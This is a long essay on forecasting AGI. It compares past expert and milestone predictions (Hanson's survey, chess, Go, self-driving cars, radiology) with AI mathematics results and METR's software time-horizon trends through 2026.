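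To test analogy, Christiano gave one of OpenAI's language models ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell had studied with a program called Copycat. The model got nine right. In the one it missed, *a* changes to *ab* and the question is what *z* changes to. The model answered *z b*, and Christiano presumed that the intended answer was *z y*, since the alphabet has nothing after *z*.

Ten letter puzzles test only a small part of analogical reasoning, so they can't show on their own that the field reached human level 370 years early. But more demanding work also suggests that progress has been faster than Mitchell estimated. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects that anyone will need him to prove a theorem. Finding a proof often depends on noticing that a new problem resembles an old one. AI probably couldn't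 do this well enough to make Aaronson unnecessary if it were only about 8% of the way to human-level analogy, as Mitchell's rate implies for today.

The estimates failed most clearly for language. Cardie's answer implied that AI would reach human level in 2093, and Kautz's implied 2196. In 2014 Peter Norvig, who broadly agreed with Cardie, told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. In 2022 Christiano found it difficult to write down any language task on which models did worse than people. Researchers had begun to use language mainly to pose harder problems about other subjects.

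In 2026, language models usually give good answers to detailed questions about law, medicine and physics. Their remaining faults are mostly of other kinds, such as invented facts and poor long-term memory. If language processing reached human level in the early 2020s, even Cardie's estimate of progress, the highest for any unfinished field, implied a date about seventy years too late.

Knowledge representation is harder to score, and Christiano skipped it because he didn't know what Shanahan's 10% referred to. The field may have become less relevant than either of them expected. Davis recalls that Hanson predicted AI would be able to use CYC, a large hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Instead, language models learned from ordinary writing first. They answer common-sense questions although no one has settled how a program should represent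 the facts, so progress in knowledge representation was a poor measure of progress toward giving programs common sense.

The pessimists' case looks strongest in robotic grasping. Dollar estimated that the field had come less than 1% of the way to human level in twenty years, which implied a wait of about two thousand years, though he also reported noticeable acceleration. In 2022 Christiano thought it would be very hard to argue that grasping had come less than another 10% of the way in the previous decade. Grasping is harder with real hands and objects than in simulation, where he thought it might already be at roughly human level.

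Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed by 2027. Aaronson says that he still unloads the dishwasher himself. Years earlier, a researcher on Yudkowsky's conference panel had picked that chore as one AI would not manage within two years. Dollar's estimate of two thousand years now seems very unlikely, but he was right that his field had further to go than most.

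The wider debate has moved in the same direction as the language results. *Thoughts on short timelines* doubted that growing interest could speed AI up much, since there was already plenty of excitement and perhaps hype. A commenter named Matthew disagreed and offered to bet on specific predictions for the next ten years, including that programs would be able to do high school mathematics and write news that readers couldn't reliably tell from a journalist's. Both of these predictions came true several years before the ten years were up.

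The essay's ten years end in late 2028, so the outcome it gave a 1 or 2% chance may still not happen. But in the debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil, the more sceptical guest, put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and the other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it at more than 50%.

Experts have also underestimated progress over shorter periods. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with results from the previous eighteen months. AI experts expected too little progress, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it by more. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd has some stake in this conclusion because he argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he says his own forecasts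 were too slow as well. The forecasts covered only a short period and concerned near-term capabilities rather than the whole distance to AGI.

### Hanson's later forecasts

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and possibly several. A few years later, when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he gave a median estimate of roughly 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* He was very uncertain about the date but "pretty sure" that AGI would not come within thirty years, and he offered to bet on that.

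He explained his caution by recalling that in 1983, as a graduate student in physics, he read about dramatic new AI demonstrations, decided that human-level AI must be close, and left for Silicon Valley. He was wrong, and he says similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. This history is a good reason to distrust the feeling that AGI is near, but a weaker reason to expect it only after 2050, because people would have been impressed too early several times even if the last wave of demonstrations were the one that led to AGI.

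By then he preferred to measure the distance by the share of the world's income that goes to AI. Human workers received by far the largest share, followed by machines in general and then computers. AI's share was very small and growing very slowly. People can measure this share, unlike "5% of the way to human level". But it may rise very late, because an AI that does 90% of a job often still needs a person to do the rest, and most of the pay may go to that person until the last tenth is automated.

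Another of his arguments makes the date depend on birth rates. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, which will shrink once population falls. If the economy doubles every *D* years until it peaks and then halves every *H* years, all the innovation after the peak adds up to what continued growth would have produced in

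$$T = D \log_2\left(1 + \frac{H}{D}\right)$$

years. With a peak in 30 years, a doubling time of 23.9 years and a halving time of 60, the world gets about 73 more years' worth of innovation before a pause that might last for centuries. Other assumptions about fertility give 58 to 92. Hanson thinks it will be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI before this deadline.

The calculation assumes that innovation in AI grows along with innovation in general. But investment in AI has grown much faster than the world economy, so AI could make its share of the 73 years' progress much sooner than the average field. Hanson doesn't seem to have published a newer date. When readers of a 2026 post on pausing AI asked whether his timescale had changed, he replied that he hadn't mentioned timescales in it.

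### Vague endpoints and uneven fields

Each of Hanson's respondents had to decide what human-level ability in their field meant. Faltings and Kautz both said that constraint satisfaction had been at or past human level for twenty years. Francesca Rossi, an expert in the closely related field of constraint reasoning, answered 10%, with progress slowing. Their answers imply that human-level ability arrived in the 1990s, while hers implies that it will arrive around 2195. Presumably Faltings and Kautz were comparing a program with a person who solves the same puzzle by hand, and Rossi had something broader in mind. Timothy Meese, who answered 5%, studies the early stages of human vision. Christiano noticed that Meese may have been describing how well scientists understand human sight rather than how well machines see.

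With about fifteen answers, such differences matter a lot. Four more answers like Cardie's would have cut the median from 372 years to about 176, if the two answers that put constraint satisfaction past human level are counted as zero years. Hanson asked whoever he happened to meet and was open about how informal this was. His question was arguably better than his sample, because people had to judge a field they knew and could not redefine it afterwards.

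He also asked about acceleration, and those answers deserved more attention than they got. In 2012 he, Mitchell and Shanahan had noticed none. Between July 2015 and July 2016, David Kelley, Kautz and Legault each told him that progress had sped up in the previous two to five years, when neural networks were becoming the dominant method in speech and image recognition. A forecaster who gave those three answers more weight than the twenty-year averages would have expected a date much earlier than 2392, though the answers alone weren't enough to estimate how much earlier.

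Hanson's survey was right that fields of AI advance at very different speeds, and its order of the fields held up much better than its dates. Aaronson describes the situation in 2026 as a singularity that has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Hanson's respondents would have recognized this pattern, in which constraint solvers are far ahead of people, robot hands are among the least advanced, and language is in between.

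Expert estimates failed to predict progress in analogy and in explanations that people can understand, which Mitchell and Husfeldt had placed far behind language. Models trained on text improved at all three together. Researchers who each judged their own field had little chance of foreseeing this, because the method that advanced their field came from outside it.

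## Milestones in single tasks, from chess to mathematics

Hanson asked researchers to look back over twenty years of work in a whole field. Most people form their view of AGI from more dramatic events, such as a program beating a champion or solving a famous problem. They have done this for almost seventy years, so there is a long record of what they expected next.

In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple forerunner of today's neural networks. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine would eventually walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects the forecasts that followed. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to a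 science-fiction robot in 10 or 15 years. Marvin Minsky of MIT then forecast that researchers would substantially solve the problems of AI within a generation. Shannon's deadline passed in 1976, Simon's in 1980, and Minsky's, if a generation is thirty years, in the late 1990s.

### The first-step fallacy

These forecasters had seen real successes. In 1956 Logic Theorist, a program by Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. The next year Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and discover and prove an important new theorem.

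The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought such forecasts rested on the *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People who commit it take early success on easy cases to mean that they have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", in the words Mitchell quotes, so they count any improvement as progress, however trivial. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared them to someone who claims that the first monkey up a tree was on its way to the moon. Hubert Dreyfus was still writing about the error half a century after Simon's forecast, in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012).

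Success on easy problems can mislead people about how close a program is to solving harder ones. Suppose a program looks for a proof by trying every combination of steps, with three choices at each step. There are about 59,000 combinations of ten steps and about 3.5 billion of twenty. Trying all the ten-step combinations therefore takes only about 1/59,000 as much work as trying all the twenty-step ones, not half as much.

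Mitchell's version of the fallacy is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples of systems that people had described as first steps are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3. Five years later, nobody has built a general system out of Deep Blue or Watson. But OpenAI has developed GPT-3's design into models that write software and prove theorems, so GPT-3 may well have been a step toward AGI. The monkey in the tree is a good reminder that a success may not lead to AGI, but we can't use it to tell which successes will.

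Skeptics have also made mistakes. In 2021 Mitchell counted conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and ChatGPT appeared the next year. Papert's hostile reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), reports that Dreyfus doubted in 1967 whether a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm won 13 of 29 matches against human players. Dreyfus had also scorned chess programs, and in 1967 he lost a game to one, MIT's Mac Hack.

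### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks explained in 2017 why people make this jump so readily. When they see a machine perform a task, they credit it with the competence of a person who can do the same task. If someone looks at a photograph and says that people are playing frisbee in a park, it is safe to assume that they know roughly how far a frisbee flies and that nobody can eat one. An image-captioning program of 2017 could produce the same sentence without being able to answer questions about either fact.

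The inference works for people because someone who has one ability usually has the related ones too. A teenager who passes a driving test in one town can drive in the next, so the examiner needs to watch only half an hour of driving. A program that has one of these abilities may not have the others.

Mitchell finds the same mistake in the names of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. After programs beat people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", journalists reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only a narrow version of the skill, and on many of them programs could find the answers from statistical patterns in the questions.

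Brooks's own example is out of date, because a language model in 2026 can discuss frisbees at length. His rule still applies, since it only requires people to check for the competence instead of assuming it, and they may find that the machine has it.

### Chess, Go, driving and radiology

| Prediction | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Newell and Simon: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1957 | Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
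| Douglas Hofstadter: a program that can beat anyone at chess will be generally intelligent | 1979 | Deep Blue could only play chess |
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist: beating people at Go may take a hundred years or more | 1997 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players, in 2016 |
| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer: maybe ten years | 2014 | It took two |
| Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, economists: it is hard to imagine finding the rules for a left turn across traffic | 2004 | Google announced in 2010 that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles |
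| Elon Musk: over a million cars with full self-driving within a year | 2019 | Tesla missed the date |
| Geoffrey Hinton: deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | 2016 | American programs offered a record number of training places in 2025 |

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made the most interesting of these errors. In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he imagined a program that could beat anyone at chess but might decline to play because it was bored and preferred to talk about poetry. Deep Blue instead examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules its programmers had tuned for chess. When it won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't.

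Hofstadter thought that championship chess requires a general mind, and he expected a program that could play it to come late. An enthusiast who saw Deep Blue as nearly intelligent made the same assumption but expected AGI to come soon. If they had been right about chess, Deep Blue's victory would have been overwhelming evidence that AGI had arrived, but it showed instead that a program can play championship chess without a general mind. Chess ratings were a good guide to when computers would win at chess. In 1990, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the champion by 1998, which was almost exactly right.

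Forecasts about self-driving cars were wrong in both directions, some too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Among the pessimists, Levy and Murnane assumed, as Lanier did about software generally, that a programmer would have to write down what a driver does. The optimists had seen cars improve quickly. In the US Defense Department's desert race of 2004, the best car covered under 8 miles, and a year later five cars finished a 132-mile course. Mitchell quotes a 2015 *Guardian* headline predicting that readers would ride permanently in the back seat from 2020, and a *Business Insider* forecast of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020.

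A demonstration drive can't show that a car is safe, because serious accidents are rare. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The early demonstrations covered the easy situations, and most of the work was in handling the rest. Still, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in late 2020, and by 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities.

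Hinton, whose research on neural networks made much of modern AI possible, mistook one task, analyzing images, for a radiologist's whole job. Radiologists also decide which scans to take, perform procedures and talk to other doctors, and a hospital needs someone to be responsible for the diagnosis. In 2025 he said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

Mitchell's second fallacy, that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard", explains some of this record. People do not notice how much work their brains do when they see a street or walk through a crowd, so they underestimate how hard these things are to automate. They respect chess and Go because both feel difficult. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. It explains the Go and driving forecasts well, but not Newell and Simon's, since they expected success at a board game thirty years too early.

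### AlphaGo's rating and AlphaZero's method

In 1997 the *New York Times* suggested that a computer victory at Go would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. Google DeepMind's own figures for its Go programs are a useful test of that idea because they show some of the fastest progress in the history of AI.

| Program | Elo rating | Known for |
|---|---|---|
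| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat the European champion in October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Won 60 online games against professionals around the start of 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Learned without human games; published in October 2017 |

The gain is 2,041 points in two years, or about 1,000 a year. Chess programs had gained about 50 a year over four decades, according to Grace's figures. Under the Elo formula, a player with an advantage of *D* points can expect to score

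$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

so the 2017 program should lose only about one game in 127,000 to the 2015 program. But no Elo rating corresponds to AGI. The program could have gained another 2,000 points and still been unable to play chess, or even to play Go on a larger board without new training.

A high rating does not even guarantee competence at Go. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program built along similar lines. It won by letting KataGo surround its stones in a loop, because KataGo did not detect the threat to that loop. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program. A person with a professional's rating would have seen the danger, which is what Brooks warned about.

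AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, is more interesting for AGI than anything in the rating table. DeepMind used one learning method for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), and gave it only the rules of each game. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. On DeepMind's large computers, it overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training and a champion shogi program after about two. Deep Blue's builders had spent years tuning their machine for chess, and little of that tuning would have helped with shogi.

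One test of a milestone is whether its method works on other tasks or only improves the score on the original one. AlphaGo's later ratings showed only improvement at Go, while AlphaZero showed that the method also worked for other games. Even so, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play Go. A method that transfers is weaker evidence of generality than a single trained system that can do many different things, as language models can.

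AlphaZero's method was also limited because it needed exact rules, a clear result and millions of practice games, none of which are available for running a company or raising a child. Mathematics has the first two, because a computer can check a formal proof against exact rules. In 2024 DeepMind combined AlphaZero's method with a language model to make AlphaProof. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for high school students.

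### The shifting definition of AI

Researchers have long complained that critics stop counting a task as AI once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said in about 1970 that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that as soon as a technique works, people treat it as a separate field, as happened with speech and character recognition. In his 1990 forecast of the chess result, he said people would then have to think better of computers, worse of themselves or worse of chess, and would probably think worse of chess.

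He was right about that, but people also had a good reason to stop believing that chess required general intelligence, because a machine without it had won. The complaint is fair when critics revise their definition every time and never say what would satisfy them, since they can then claim that AGI is as far away as ever, whatever machines achieve.

Wood's 2010 exchange with Martin Budden was partly about this definition. Budden did not count chess or navigation programs as advances in AI. He also excluded machine translation, which he attributed to "brute force analysis on huge quantities of text", and a car that could drive itself on a motorway, which he thought would only combine existing technologies. Wood saw such programs as modules for a future AGI. Budden agreed that they might be useful, but considered them advances in computer science or engineering, and thought it unhelpful to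 credit AI with progress in neighboring fields. He expected real advances in general AI eventually, but not within the decade.

The brute-force analysis of text proved the most important item on Budden's list. Google's researchers first tested the transformer mainly on translation, and companies then trained transformers on far more text to make the broadest AI systems so far. So Wood was right that translation would help, though it contributed a method rather than a finished module. His decade of disagreement with Budden ended in January 2020, four months before OpenAI published GPT-3, so even Budden's date was nearly reasonable. Neither of them could have known in 2010 that translation would matter more to AGI than chess or navigation, because the evidence then showed only that programs were getting better at each task.

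### Mathematics in 2026

The second half of Newell and Simon's prediction was that a computer would prove an important new theorem by 1967. When this came true depends on what counts as "important". In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s. Thirty years later AI models began to settle problems that many of the best mathematicians had tried to solve.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, traces this run of results back to May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids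 flow, and for about 90 years nobody had known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can.

According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), as many as 10,000 agents worked at once for 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. OpenAI had set them on all six unsolved Millennium problems, and they solved one, Navier–Stokes. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already spent nearly a year on closely related problems with the help of AI. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it started after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved. OpenAI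 says that its agents saw none of the pair's work before its release.

In October, OpenAI released hundreds of further results at once. On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and those locations help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. It was the last of Hilbert's three problems to be solved, though he had expected it to be the first.

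The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the maintainers of Lean's main mathematical library certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers, some from third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. There is no paper for people to read. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres also contrasts the months of expert guidance behind this proof with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

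Forecasters had expected all of this much later. Williams says that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

These results are much better evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's victory. The companies' models are broad systems that also write software and answer medical questions, and they solved problems in many areas of mathematics. But a computer can check proofs automatically, just as it could check the decompiled games. Yudkowsky said people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the mathematical "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams accepts that Yudkowsky may be right, but also that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and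 code. In that case, a model could prove the hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Yudkowsky named his canary in advance, which counts in his favor because nobody can accuse him of choosing the milestone afterwards. But Hofstadter named his in advance too, and a milestone matters only if the task needs the ability that people associate with it. In March Tao had said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that a solution needs a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof may contain either, but it is too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet.

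### Solving problems and understanding them

In the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields. They object that AI companies treat solving problems as the goal, when it is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, because people could not reach one without it. Mathematicians then spent years simplifying the argument until students could learn it from a textbook.

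The medallists were worried about mathematics and made no forecast of AGI, but forecasters can use their distinction. If solving a famous problem no longer guarantees new insight, a list of solved problems overstates how much of a mathematician's work AI can do. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind answers in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. He points to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is thousands of pages long and more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. This is a fair defense of very long proofs, but it doesn't show that a model which finds them can also decide what is worth proving.

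The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows the difference between a better score and a new idea more clearly. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form

$$y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$$

and its rank is, roughly, the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions that are fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* set a rank of 30 as a challenge, in the hope that an AI that met it would need a useful new idea.

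In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank 30 and then 31, and Epoch AI marked the problem as solved. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves came from the technique Elkies pioneered twenty years earlier. Searchers have since gone through about ten billion billion curves and found three of rank at least 32. One searcher, Samuel Li, has also gone beyond brute force by finding several new surfaces to search. Nobody knows how to settle whether ranks have an upper limit, and Blair Butler, who helped find one of the record curves, thinks this needs something genuinely new.

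Here the score rose but the method stayed the same, so the record is poor evidence of whether AI can invent a new approach. *Quanta* published this account of AI's current limits on November 19, the day before Alpöge released the Riemann proof.

### From mathematics to AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about AGI largely because of mathematics. In 2025, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the show notes of the Limitless Podcast. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

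Patel describes how quickly models improved at mathematics. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2024 they could barely solve problems from a high school contest, and in 2025 they won gold at the Olympiad. A year later one of them solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel uses this point to argue that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either.

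Patel argues that skill at mathematics will speed up AI research, and that faster research will supply whatever is missing. He does not argue that a system good at mathematics must be nearly general. Grinding through conjectures is of limited use to mathematicians because they mostly want concepts, whereas AI companies mostly want a training recipe that works, even if nobody understands why. Patel thinks much of the progress comes from persistence and from connecting known ideas. His example is the transformer, which his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, says people could have invented two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

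This is a better argument than the ones Dreyfus attacked, because it explains how reaching the milestone would help to reach the goal. Climbing a tree would be progress towards the moon if it made the monkey better at designing rockets. Some evidence also supports Patel's argument. After three months inside Anthropic, the evaluation group METR concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to Anthropic's use of AI.

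The comparison between a proof and an experiment is the weakest part of the argument. Lean took 17 hours to confirm the Navier–Stokes result. A company may have to train a large model for weeks to find out whether a new training recipe works at full size, because a recipe that helps a small model doesn't always help a large one. Agents can test ten thousand proof steps at once, but that many training experiments have to share the same chips. The transformer example is also easier to believe in hindsight, when Douglas knows which of the existing ideas to combine.

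Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the route for a similar reason. In the debate that Patel published on November 27, he said that his main disagreement with people who expect superintelligence soon is about what AI can achieve with a fixed pool of computing power and data. They expect better AI to use that pool efficiently enough to make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in this, so he gives low odds to superintelligence before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He is more optimistic about narrow progress, and expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam.

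A hypothetical example shows how much a forecast depends on the second step. Suppose Patel and Erdil both gave a 70% chance that AI will match the best AI researchers by 2028. If Patel gave an 80% chance that this would lead to expert-level AI in every field by 2030, his overall probability would be 56%. If Erdil gave that second step a 20% chance, his overall probability would be 14%, a quarter of Patel's, even if they agreed about every theorem of 2026.

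Patel concedes part of the skeptics' case in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He says that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity, and that people who think a system like GPT-6 can already automate all office work are totally wrong. His date therefore depends on human or AI researchers finding out how to give models those abilities. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence that AI can help with this, but it doesn't show how long it will take.

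## Measured trends in the software tasks AI can complete

Patel changed his mind because of mathematics, but his forecast depends on AI speeding up AI research, much of which is writing and running programs. METR, the group that studied Anthropic, measures how well AI models do this kind of work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) quotes a description of METR's main chart as "the most important chart in the world".

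### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and rewriting a trading simulation to run 30 times as fast on graphics chips takes eight hours.

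METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and defined each task's length as the average time of its successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates success to task length:

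$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. Fitting the equation to the model's results gives *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The parameter *β* determines how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long (24 minutes), the curve implies an 88% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 12% chance of completing a 20-hour one.

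METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the task is for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

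The human times come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. When METR gave contractors real issues from its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If that ratio also held for longer tasks, a 12-hour horizon would equal 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of a maintainer's work.

### A trend that outgrew its tests

In METR's first results, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 50% horizon, at about 50 minutes. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The horizon doubled about every seven months over those six years.

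METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much the doubling time depends on the tasks and the period:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using the original estimates for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

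Progress seems to have sped up, but part of the change comes from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. This makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the old and new task sets probably differ slightly in difficulty.

The choice of units can also make progress look faster than it was. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. On the enlarged set, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in 2025. Much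 of the rapid increase between them was therefore in the range where difficulty hardly rises, but later gains can't be explained this way.

The tasks soon became too easy to measure the newest models reliably. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person over eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated how long the others would take. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

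In November, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the original plot as four months and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

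### The date of a month-long horizon

If the trend continues, the horizon after *t* days is

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

where $h_0$ is the horizon at the start and *d* is the doubling time. Solving for the date at which it reaches some target *H* gives

$$t = d \log_2\left(\frac{H}{h_0}\right)$$

METR counts a month as 167 working hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early February 2026, that is 3.8 doublings away.

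| Doubling time | Implied horizon in early December 2026 | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 35 hours | February 2028 |
| 131 days | 60 hours | June 2027 |
| 120 days | 69 hours | May 2027 |
| 89 days | 127 hours | January 2027 |

The wait is proportional to the doubling time, *d*, so halving *d* halves the wait. Kwa and colleagues estimated in 2025, by simple extrapolation, that AI would reach the month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, which is later than every date in the table.

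Errors in the starting horizon have a limited effect on the projected date. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which at 131 days each shifts the date by about five months. Opus 4.6's confidence interval is wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours, and shifts the date more. The month-long horizon would have arrived in July 2026 starting from the upper end, and would arrive in November 2027 starting from the lower end.

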